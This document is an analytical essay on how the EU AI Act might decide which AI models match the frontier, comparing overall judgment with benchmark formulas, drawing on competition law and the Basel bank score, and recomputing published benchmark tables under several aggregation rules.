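Benchmarks go out of date, and so does any formula built on them. Vanschoren refers to a recommendation that the authorities revise capability benchmarks, thresholds and reference models every six months, and suggests doing the same for safety benchmarks. If the formula were in a delegated act, the European Parliament and the Council could take up to six months to scrutinise each revision, so the next revision could be due before the previous one took effect. Officials who weigh evidence case by case can use a new benchmark as soon as they trust it.

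Much of the evidence also has no common scale. A provider might send benchmark scores, a forecast from smaller training runs, a description of the training data and a report from experts who spent weeks trying to make the model misbehave. Anyone writing a formula has to leave out whatever they cannot turn into a number, and needs a special rule to stop a shaky forecast from counting as much as a measurement. Officials judging without a formula can give the forecast less weight. They can also act on one alarming result, such as specialist-level hacking skill, that an average would hide.

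The third argument is that a formula can be gamed, because a provider who knows it also knows which benchmark to fail on purpose. Without a formula, a deliberate failure would mainly attract attention. If a model equalled the reference model on three benchmarks and trailed it by 30 points on the fourth, officials could ask for the transcripts, rerun the test or disregard the score. Training compute is a useful check because it is probably harder to understate than a capability.

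### What the AI Act supports

The clearest support is in the rules on designation. Under *Recital 111*, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, the Commission should decide on the basis of an "overall assessment" of the criteria in Annex XIII. There are seven:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use;
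- the types of input and output;
- benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- the number of registered end-users.

Benchmarks are part of one of the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which sets no weights, ranking or minimum score. Three criteria concern what went into the model and two concern how many people use it. Because a designation can rest on impact as well as capabilities, the Commission could probably designate a widely used model that trails the frontier on every benchmark. The Annex is therefore broader than a test of frontier parity. Under *Article 52*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission can also specify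 and update the criteria by delegated act, so it could add detail about benchmarks while keeping the overall assessment.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials would also consider training compute and benchmark scores together, without fixed weights, when a provider contests the compute presumption.

The support for an overall judgment is weaker when a model is classified by capability alone. The technical tools that Article 51(1)(a) requires sound more like measurement than judgment, and the recital mentions an overall assessment only for designation. The European Commission also says it will specify those tools further in delegated acts. The most natural reading is that the Act permits an overall judgment now, with a firmer method expected later.

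### Market power and bananas

EU competition law has relied on overall judgment for decades. It prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, meaning economic strength that lets a firm act largely independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. In the leading case, *United Brands v Commission* (1978), the Court of Justice held that dominance generally derives from several factors that need not be decisive on their own.

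United Brands supplied about 45% of the bananas in the countries at issue. The Commission also considered how the company grew, shipped, ripened and advertised them. The company owned more than 30,000 hectares of plantations and owned or chartered more than 40 refrigerated ships, while the Alba group, a rival, had nine. Its branded bananas sold for 30 to 40% more than its unbranded ones. The Court found United Brands dominant even though the company argued that it had lost money in 1974, that its market share was falling and that it had sometimes done badly in price wars.

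One factor can weigh more than the others under this method. In *Hilti* (case T-30/89, 1991, available on BAILII), the EU's Court of First Instance restated the method and called very large market shares "highly important". The Commission could likewise treat benchmark results as highly important when it assesses frontier parity.

The judges also had to decide which market to measure before they could weigh anything. United Brands wanted the Court to consider the whole market for fresh fruit, in which its share would have been much smaller. After two dozen paragraphs on the question, the Court concluded that bananas were a separate market, partly because they are soft, seedless and easy to handle, which suits the very young, the old and the sick. Officials judging an AI model would likewise have to decide which capabilities count before weighing them, so an overall judgment still needs a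 basket.

Courts can check such judgments if the regulator gives reasons. In *United Brands* the Court annulled the finding of unfair prices because the Commission had not proved it adequately, and reduced the fine from 1,000,000 to 850,000 units of account. But the judgment came four years after the first complaint and more than two years after the Commission's decision. A model at the frontier when a dispute began could be obsolete before a court ruled.

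### The Basel score for banks

Bank supervisors faced a question closer to the AI Act's and chose a formula. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets minimum standards for bank regulation, developed a method to identify global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy. These banks must hold extra capital to absorb losses. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, in the version in force since January 2021, contains this scheme:

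| Category | Weight | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20% | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 20% | Claims and liabilities across borders (10% each) |
| Interconnectedness | 20% | Assets within the financial system, liabilities within it, and securities outstanding (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability | 20% | Assets held in custody and payments (6.67% each); underwriting and trading volume (3.33% each) |
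| Complexity | 20% | Over-the-counter derivatives, assets without observable market prices, and trading and available-for-sale securities (6.67% each) |

A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the total for a sample of large banks, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The overall score is the average of the five category scores. Banks that score above 130 are G-SIBs. They fall into buckets 100 points wide, and each higher bucket has a higher capital requirement.

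The Basel Committee fixed the cut-off at the end of 2012, but the totals change, so a bank's score can fall when other banks grow faster. A similar rule for AI models would track the frontier without anyone having to raise the cut-off.

The Committee preferred this method to statistical models and to methods with only a few indicators, which it considered less robust. But equal weights had an unintended effect. In 2013 the Committee found that substitutability, which reflects how hard it would be to replace a bank's services, counted for too much at banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody. It capped the category at 500 points, so a bank with 900 points there would lose 80 points from its overall score.

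Supervisors can depart from the score, but the Committee expects such cases to be rare and requires well-documented, verifiable information. Their judgment must concern the impact of a bank's failure, not its likelihood. Similarly, the Commission does not accept a provider's safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the class. A bank's home supervisor needs stronger justification to lower the bank's capital requirement than to raise it.

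The Committee publishes the cut-off, the totals and the banks' indicators so that banks can see how their actions would change their scores. Banks also appear to have used this information for *window-dressing*, shrinking some activities just before the reporting date and expanding them again afterwards. For example, a bank with a score of 131 and 3% of the sample's over-the-counter derivatives (contracts traded directly between parties instead of on an exchange) could lower its score to 129 by cutting those derivatives by about a tenth at year-end.

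Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, attribute around half of the year-end falls in these derivatives to the framework's incentives. They estimate the reduction at about 3 to 5% of total global activity a year. Their underlying paper, *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (2024), uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between groups that a policy affects differently. This is better evidence of a cause than the year-end dip alone. Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, also found signs of window-dressing. The trade associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA, which represent financial firms, dispute that the evidence is robust. It is also unclear from an aggregate estimate how many banks escaped the cut-off or a higher bucket.

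The Committee responded by consulting on replacing year-end values with averages over the year, according to Finadium, a securities finance consultancy. Averages would make a brief reduction much less useful to a bank and would let the Committee keep its formula.

A published formula can also improve behaviour. The Committee wants banks to become less systemically important, and a developer who trained a less capable model to stay outside the class would reduce risk too. Window-dressing and deliberately failing a benchmark, however, lower the score but leave most of the danger in place.

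Formulas also need maintenance. A later version of the Basel text, reproduced in Better Regulation's *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* (2023), takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a changed review process. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed updating the coefficients of a second formula it uses for American banks and adjusting them every year for economic growth and inflation. The proposal, available on govinfo, is meant to align the extra capital better with risk. Benchmark scores at the frontier change much faster than bank balance sheets, so an AI formula would need more frequent updates.

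### Two triggers

Vanschoren proposes sorting models by numbers first, then considering a wider range of evidence. His framework pairs a capability trigger with safety benchmarks, which test for harmful output, dangerous behaviour or ease of misuse. He argues that a model's risk does not always match its capability, since a model below the frontier on general tests may still be useful for a cyberattack. He says a simple numerical score "will not suffice" to establish a complete risk profile. His claim concerns risk, so a single score might still be enough to establish frontier parity.

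Testing would proceed in two tiers:

1. Every general-purpose model takes fairly cheap capability tests, along with efficient tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that falls below the capability threshold and raises no red flags generally needs no further testing, unless it is meant for a highly sensitive field.
2. Models above the threshold take targeted tests for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. So do models for high-risk uses such as medical diagnostics, whatever their capabilities.

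A group of experts from several disciplines would set the threshold and the red flags. Vanschoren also wants human experts to probe models for weaknesses that fixed tests miss. He gives no rule for turning the second-tier results into a classification, so officials would still have to weigh them.

It is also unclear how the two triggers combine. If both were required, a frontier model with good safety results would be excluded, although high-impact capabilities are sufficient under Article 51(1)(a). If either were enough, a weak model with bad safety results could be included, although the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. Vanschoren describes safety benchmarks as a filter for models with dangerous tendencies "regardless of their general intelligence", which suggests that one trigger is enough. Under current law, safety results would fit best as evidence for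 designation, and the Commission could mention them explicitly in Annex XIII.

The second trigger would also rest on less mature tests. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations but notes that many cover very specific problems and many include AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. Some of his examples also measure capability, so the two triggers would partly measure the same thing. For instance, he lists METR's measurements of task length under loss of control, but a model that can work alone for hours is not necessarily inclined to resist human control.

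### Weights that nobody states

The main objection to overall judgment is that a provider, especially one below the compute threshold, cannot know the result in advance. Two teams of officials might also reach different conclusions from the same scores.

An overall judgment still weights the benchmarks, even if the weights are unstated. Suppose Models E and F both match the reference model, except that E scores 12 points lower in mathematics and F scores 12 points lower in programming. If all the other evidence is the same and the Commission puts F in the class but leaves E out, it has given more weight to 12 points in mathematics than to 12 points in programming. If it decides consistently, outsiders could eventually reconstruct much of its rule, so it might as well have published one. Inconsistent decisions would give similar models different duties, and a provider could challenge them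 as unequal treatment.

Defenders can reply that guidelines narrow the range of possible results. The Commission has already issued such guidelines on whether a model is general-purpose. It allowed exceptions to its 10^23 criterion in both directions and gave one example of a model in scope and nine out of scope. One of the nine is a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech. It meets the criterion but can do too little to count as general-purpose. There is no comparable set of examples for frontier parity.

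Publishing the reasons would help as well. The Commission must give its reasons to the provider, but Article 52 does not require it to publish them. It must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. If a provider successfully contested the presumption, other providers might learn only that its model was missing from the list. The Commission could publish summaries of its reasons that leave out confidential details.

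Even then, precedents would accumulate slowly. Competition lawyers can draw on decades of decisions about market shares, but the AI Act's extra duties may apply to only a few providers, and the benchmarks used in one decision may be obsolete by the next.

Using a formula as a first screen would make fewer cases unpredictable. The Commission has a similar screen in competition law, where its 2009 guidance on enforcement priorities describes dominance as unlikely below a 40% market share. For AI models, it could publish a basket and an average, then presume that any model at or above the reference model's average is in the class and any model more than 15 points below it is out. Officials would decide the cases in between and could override either presumption on strong evidence, such as an exceptional hacking result.

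Model C, with an average of 68 against the reference model's 72.5, would fall in the middle band, and officials would have to explain whether its 20-point gap in mathematics matters. The band would also make it less rewarding to game the tests. A provider that lowered its score to just under the reference average would still face a closer look from officials, and to score 15 points below the average it would have to fail the tests much more conspicuously.

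## One table of scores under seven rules

Two officials could agree on the benchmarks, the scores and the reference model and still disagree about which models match the frontier if they combine the scores differently. Hobbhahn and colleagues published the scores of 33 models on four benchmarks, with GPT-4o as an illustrative reference model, so anyone can apply several rules to the same scores and see how often the answer changes.

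Seven rules are easy to compare on this table. Four count benchmarks, requiring a model to reach GPT-4o's score on all four, or on at least three, two or one. The other three compare a model's equal average, geometric mean or PC1 score with GPT-4o's. The comparison omits ability estimates like Epoch AI's because, when no scores are missing, they rank models much as a weighted average does. It also omits overall judgment because no arithmetic can reproduce it.

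The study reports the scores, the PC1 values and some tests of how stable the ranking is, but not how many models qualify under each rule. The counts, averages and geometric means below are new calculations from its printed scores, and every count includes GPT-4o.

### How many models qualify

| Rule | Models that qualify | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks | 5 | o3-mini, o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
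| At least three | 7 | Those five, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 |
| Equal average | 9 | Those seven, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B |
| PC1 | 9 | The same nine |
| Geometric mean | 10 | Those nine and Mistral Large |
| At least two | 11 | The nine, GPT-4o mini and Amazon Nova Pro, but not Mistral Large |
| At least one | 16 | Those eleven, Mistral Large, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B |

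Five models qualify under every rule and 17 under none, so the status of the other 11, a third of the field, depends on the choice of rule. More than three times as many models qualify under the loosest rule as under the strictest.

The table shows the models whose status changes between rules, plus GPT-4o for comparison and Llama 3.1 405B, which comes close but never qualifies. Scores are percentages, and "reached" is the number of benchmarks on which the model equals or beats GPT-4o.

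| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Reached | Average | Geometric mean | PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3 | 61.1 | 71.5 | 86.0 | 3 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 2.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3 | 55.1 | 66.2 | 88.4 | 3 | 71.5 | 70.4 | 1.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.4 | 53.5 | 61.4 | 82.3 | 2 | 66.4 | 65.6 | 1.34 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4 | 44.9 | 60.3 | 82.3 | 2 | 64.7 | 63.2 | 1.11 |
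| GPT-4o | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 4 | 63.8 | 61.0 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 1 | 63.5 | 61.2 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63.2 | 44.4 | 52.1 | 87.8 | 2 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 0.80 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 68.8 | 43.9 | 49.2 | 81.7 | 2 | 60.9 | 59.0 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 82.9 | 0 | 59.3 | 56.0 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.4 | 44.4 | 37.7 | 81.1 | 1 | 58.2 | 55.4 | 0.49 |
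| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 46.7 | 50.0 | 27.1 | 63.4 | 1 | 46.8 | 44.8 | −0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.8 | 29.8 | 47.7 | 57.9 | 1 | 44.3 | 43.1 | −0.93 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.3 | 39.3 | 73.3 | 15.2 | 1 | 34.0 | 24.6 | −1.75 |

### Why these models switch

GPT-4o's uneven ranking across benchmarks explains most of the differences between the counting rules. It ranks fifth of the 33 models on HumanEval and seventh on MMLU-Pro, but joint twelfth on GPQA-diamond and fourteenth on MATH-level-5. Its score is therefore much harder to match on the first two benchmarks than on the last two.

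The strictest rule, which requires a model to reach GPT-4o on all four benchmarks, gives the same result as requiring HumanEval alone, because the five models that reach GPT-4o on HumanEval also reach it on the other three. Hobbhahn and colleagues think HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, may already be too easy to separate frontier models. DeepSeek-V3 beats GPT-4o on the other three benchmarks, including by 18.6 points on MATH-level-5, but fails the rule because it is 1.8 points behind on HumanEval. Similarly, the seven models that pass the "at least three" rule are the seven that reach GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro.

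Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B are behind on both MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, but their averages are ahead because they lead by more than 12 points on MATH-level-5. Strict counting rules prevent a large lead on one benchmark from making up for deficits on others.

Whether Mistral Large matches GPT-4o depends on which kind of average the regulator uses. Mistral Large trails by 3.8 points on MMLU-Pro, 2.0 on GPQA-diamond and 3.6 on HumanEval, and leads by 8.0 on MATH-level-5. Its total is 1.4 points lower, so its equally weighted arithmetic mean is about a third of a point below GPT-4o's. The geometric mean depends on ratios instead of points. Because GPT-4o's mathematics score is low, Mistral Large's 8-point lead makes its score 17% higher, while its other three scores are each only 4 to 5% lower, so it comes out slightly ahead.

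GPT-4o mini and Nova Pro qualify under the "at least two" rule and Mistral Large does not, although its average is higher than theirs. Their second match is on GPQA-diamond, which has 198 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The printed percentages correspond to 87 correct answers each for GPT-4o and Nova Pro, and 88 for GPT-4o mini. Nova Pro therefore qualifies by tying GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini by answering one more question correctly.

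The "at least one" rule produces the strangest results. Llama 3 8B, a small model, trails GPT-4o by more than 30 points on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, yet it qualifies because it is a tenth of a point ahead on MATH-level-5. Llama 3.1 405B averages 15 points higher than Llama 3 8B but does not qualify, because it trails GPT-4o on every benchmark, though only narrowly on MMLU-Pro.

A small margin would do little to make the rules more consistent. If the regulator ignored deficits of up to one point on each benchmark, the "at least one" rule would admit 19 models instead of 16, adding Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small. The other three counting rules would admit the same models. A one-point margin on the equal average would add Mistral Large.

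PC1 and the equal average give the same nine models and put the first 20 in the same order, much as Hobbhahn and colleagues expected. Their screening thresholds wouldn't change the result, since all nine models pass them. On this table, then, a regulator gains nothing by using the more complicated formula.

### Leaving out one benchmark

The choice of benchmarks can matter as much as the choice between similar rules. If the regulator keeps the equal average and GPT-4o as the reference, leaving out any one benchmark changes the class.

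| Benchmark left out | GPT-4o's average | Models that qualify | Change from the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 9 | |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.6 | 11 | Mistral Large and GPT-4o mini enter |
| GPQA-diamond | 70.4 | 10 | Mistral Large enters |
| MATH-level-5 | 69.2 | 7 | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B leave |
| HumanEval | 55.0 | 10 | Mistral Large enters |

Mistral Large trails GPT-4o by only 1.4 points in total, but by more than that on each of MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond and HumanEval. Leaving out any one of the three therefore puts it ahead. Leaving out MATH-level-5 instead lowers the rank of models that ranked where they did because of their math scores.

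### A stable ranking with an unstable class

Hobbhahn and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion from similar tests of PC1. They call their approach "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", but they also call the analysis preliminary and say a more rigorous one is needed.

They measured robustness with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the models. It is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, all divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. With 33 models there are 528 pairs.

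| Change to the table | Kendall's tau against the original ranking |
|---|---|
| Remove one benchmark | 0.913 (MMLU-Pro), 0.928 (GPQA-diamond), 0.920 (MATH-level-5), 0.932 (HumanEval) |
| Remove two benchmarks | 0.80 to 0.88, depending on the pair |
| Add random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.966 |
| Add noise of 5 points | 0.913 |
| Add noise of 10 points | 0.721 and 0.818 both printed |
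| Remove 1, 5 or 10 random models | 0.999, 0.997 and 0.993 |
| Remove 20 random models | 0.978 |
| Remove 30 random models | 0.813 |

The study gives two values for the largest noise without explaining why. Only 0.818 corresponds to a whole number of reversed pairs among 33 models, so the other may be left over from an earlier run. The results for removing models are averages over 100 random draws, which could hide occasional large changes.

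Removing a benchmark reversed only 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs, so the study's finding that the overall ranking is stable seems right. But the table runs from models that could barely answer anything to the best models of early 2025, so most pairs are far enough apart that almost any reasonable method would order them correctly. Only the 32 pairs that include GPT-4o matter for classification.

Tau is only loosely related to which models are in the class. If the order were reversed within the nine models that qualify under PC1 and within the 24 that don't, tau would fall to −0.18, but no model would change status. If instead GPT-4o slipped from ninth place to sixteenth and the other models kept their order, only seven pairs would reverse. Tau would be 0.973, higher than in any of the study's tests of removing a benchmark, but the class would grow from nine models to 16.

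Noise can also change the result for models close to the line. If every score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the smallest that Hobbhahn and colleagues tried, Mistral Large would have about a 42% chance of overtaking GPT-4o on the equal average, and Qwen2.5 72B would have about a 30% chance of falling behind GPT-4o. They call even this much noise large, and real errors may well be smaller. But Mistral Large trails GPT-4o by so little that a standard deviation of one point would still give it a 31% chance of overtaking.

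Any rule, not just PC1, has this problem when its cut-off falls in a crowded part of the ranking. A regulator choosing a rule would learn more from a test that counted how many models changed status, particularly near the cut-off.

### What faulty scores do to each rule

Hobbhahn and colleagues call the table a mock example meant to show that the method is possible, and say it has "many known failures". They filled in a few missing scores with statistical estimates but did not mark which ones. They also point out DeepSeek-R1's failed run and warn that the table may contain other special cases.

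The table's estimates probably include the GPQA-diamond scores of Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B. Both are 39.3%, the only GPQA-diamond score in the table that doesn't correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 198. Neither reaches GPT-4o's score, so they don't affect the results of the counting rules.

DeepSeek-R1's run was broken. Its recorded scores are 49.9, 7.1, 26.5 and 22.6, so all seven rules exclude it, and no rule could correct for scores that are nearly all wrong. DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek built R1 on, qualifies under six. QwQ-32B-Preview, another early reasoning model, shows signs of the same fault, scoring below 3% on three benchmarks but 80.5% on HumanEval.

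The rules do give different results when one score is wrong. Suppose o1-mini's HumanEval run had failed and the table recorded zero. Its average would drop to 55.4, its geometric mean to zero and its PC1 score to about 0.67, so it would fail those three rules and the rule requiring all four benchmarks. It would still reach GPT-4o's score on the other three benchmarks, so it would pass the remaining counting rules.

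False high scores have the opposite effect. Llama 2 7B scored 73.3% on MATH-level-5, above o1-preview's 73.0%, but 8.3% on MMLU-Pro, which is worse than guessing among ten options. The MATH-level-5 score is almost certainly wrong, and it puts Llama 2 7B in the class under "at least one", though not under the other six rules. Llama 3 8B's 47.7% on MATH-level-5 is also suspicious, because the much larger Llama 3 70B scored 25.5%. Five models are in the class under "at least one" but not under "at least two", and at least two of them may be there by mistake.

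Faulty scores can also affect the PC1 results of models whose own scores are sound, because the four very poor HumanEval runs lower that benchmark's coefficient. Qwen2.5 72B trails GPT-4o by 7.9 points on HumanEval, so it would fall below the cut-off if the coefficient rose from 1.98 to above about 3.4 and the other coefficients stayed the same. Removing the four runs would probably raise the coefficient that far, and eight models would then pass under PC1 instead of nine.

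A regulator worried about providers who fail a test on purpose has some reason to prefer a low required count, since one bad score then has less effect on the finding. But that rule is also the most likely to produce a false finding from a single score that is too high. Checking implausible scores before combining them would help under every rule.

### The same exercise with late-2026 models

The 33 models are old by the standards of December 2026. Comparing current leading models is a harder test because their scores are closer together and each has its own strengths.

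Artificial Analysis tests such models on the same benchmarks. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on three of them: Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf. On AA-Briefcase, which tests long business projects, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 ahead of Astra, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 next. The table below uses Astra as the reference. A word in place of a number means that Artificial Analysis's posts show whether the model is ahead of or behind Astra but give no directly comparable score.

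| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA | GDP.pdf | AA-Briefcase | Benchmarks on which it reaches Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 68.5% | 31% | Reference | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.0% | Behind | Behind | Ahead | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49.0% | Behind | Behind | Ahead | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.9% | 60% | 27% | Behind, by about 90 rating points | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | Behind | 66.7% | Behind | Behind | 0 |
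| Muse Spark 1.3 | Behind | Behind | Behind | Behind | 0 |

Only Astra qualifies if the rule requires two, three or four matches. If it requires only one, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 also qualify. If Fable 5.1 were the reference instead, Astra would reach its score on three of the four benchmarks.

The three averages can't be computed without every score. The nearest substitute is Artificial Analysis's own weighted average, the Intelligence Index. In version 4.3, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53, followed by Opus 5 at 51, Muse Spark 1.3 at 48 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 47, so two models reach Astra's level, counting Astra itself. The four benchmarks in the table make up 40% of the index, and the rest covers subjects such as factual knowledge and physics.

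The class has one to three models, depending on the rule. In absolute terms that is a much smaller range than five to 16, but Fable 5.1's status arguably matters more than Llama 3 8B's. A rule that requires two matches leaves out a model that ties for first place in the index.

No model dominates all the others. Astra trails Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase, and each of the other five models trails Astra on one or more benchmarks. Astra dominates GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 on these four benchmarks. Adding either GDPval-AA v2 or DeepSWE would end its dominance over Sol, its predecessor, and let Sol qualify under "at least one". Sol scored about 45 rating points higher than Astra on GDPval-AA v2, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, and 72% against Astra's 68% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark.

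Even one evaluator's results depend on the test set-up. Astra scored 59% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the Intelligence Index but 56% when Artificial Analysis ran it inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Results also depend on the model's reasoning setting. In a copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* from 3 December 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 1,796 at its maximum setting and 1,681 at its high setting. That 115-point gap is wider than the 82-point gap between the top-ranked Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 1,811, and Muse Wonder Full, the best model from another developer, at 1,729.

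Newer models have changed which models lead, but none is dominant. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* now puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first, but Kimi's AA-Briefcase rating is 1,672, which is 139 points below Claude Sonnet 5.5's. Astra still has the highest score on GPQA Diamond, 96.3%, only a point above Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the three benchmarks have three different leaders. GPQA Diamond is weak evidence because a point there is only two questions and the best models are close to the maximum, but the other two benchmarks are enough to rule out a dominant model.

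## Whether models have one general capability or several

A single score works as a legal test only if benchmark results mostly rise and fall together. If models that are good at mathematics are nearly always good at programming, science and office work too, one number describes them well, and the choice of benchmarks hardly matters. If these skills vary separately, any single score hides differences between models, and which differences it hides depends on the benchmarks chosen.

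Researchers study this with two related techniques. Principal component analysis, which produces PC1, finds the weighted sums of scores that vary most from model to model. Factor analysis, which psychologists use on human intelligence tests, assumes that a few unseen abilities, called factors, cause scores on different benchmarks to correlate. It treats the rest of each score as noise or as specific to that benchmark. Both techniques give the share of the variance in scores that each component or factor explains.

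For PC1, this share is closely related to the correlation between benchmarks, which is 1 when two sets of scores move in perfect step and 0 when they are unrelated. If every pair of $n$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, PC1 of the standardised scores explains

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

of the variance. With four benchmarks, that is 70% when $r$ is 0.6 and 25% when $r$ is 0, so even unrelated benchmarks produce a PC1 that explains something. When the correlations differ between pairs, putting their average into the formula gives the least that PC1 can explain.

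### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models, including versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of language-model tests. Their factor analysis produced three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), predicting the next word of a text (31%) and reasoning (17%). They concluded that the models' capabilities "are not monolithic". The factor model fitted the data poorly, as they expected with so few models, but a Bayesian analysis that is more reliable with small samples sorted the tasks into much the same three groups.

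The same data can yield three factors and still have a strong general dimension. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, a standard step that makes factors easier to interpret and usually spreads the variance more evenly among them. The average correlation between their tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, PC1 would explain at least 58% of the variance in their data.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, drew on a theory of human intelligence and expected to find a general ability with four narrower ones beneath it: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. They analysed 12 tests across 591 models, which remained after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 on a public leaderboard. The expected statistical model failed because it gave two of the narrower abilities negative leftover variance,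 which is impossible. The version that fitted had a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variance, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading combined.

The general factor explained more of the variance in language models' test scores than the 40 to 50% it usually explains in people. However, nine of the 12 tests came from one exam collection, MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such similar tests may have inflated the factor.

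Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 open base models from 21 families. Base models have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first principal component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, the third mainly reflected programming, and the three together explained about 97%.

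Hobbhahn and colleagues applied the same method to a table of 33 models and four benchmarks, where the first three components explain 69%, 18% and 6% of the variance. They note that the 69% is lower than in the earlier paper. The total of 93% is only modest evidence that the benchmarks are related, because three components out of four would explain at least 75% even if they were unrelated.

For a single model, 69% leaves room for large prediction errors. Predicting a model's MATH-level-5 result from its PC1 score alone gives an error with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Some of that error comes from the faulty runs in the table, but 12 points is more than Mistral Large's 8-point lead over GPT-4o on that benchmark.

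### Larger samples and newer benchmarks

Later work mostly confirms that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where a rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. This small difference is good evidence for a general capability, since it should be larger if mathematics and coding were separate abilities.

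Three works from 2026 repeated the analysis on other samples: *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*.

| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond | Principal components | 90% by PC1, 7% by the next component |
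| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 widely used benchmarks, with scores from Artificial Analysis | Factor analysis | 75% by a single factor |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 sets of puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm or tracking shuffled objects | Factor analysis | 72% by the largest factor, 16% by the next |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Kearns's, for example, are shares of the variance the puzzles have in common, so they would be lower as shares of the total variance.

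The number of factors can also depend on how the analyst scales the scores. When Kearns replaced percentages with a scale that stretches differences near the guessing level and near 100%, the dominant factor split into three, which explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the variance. Neither scale is obviously right, so a regulator's choice of scale would partly determine how many abilities the analysis finds.

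Small samples can be even more misleading. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, and suggests that code generation and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. But some of its correlations are based on as few as five models. In the 33-model table, the same two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.72.

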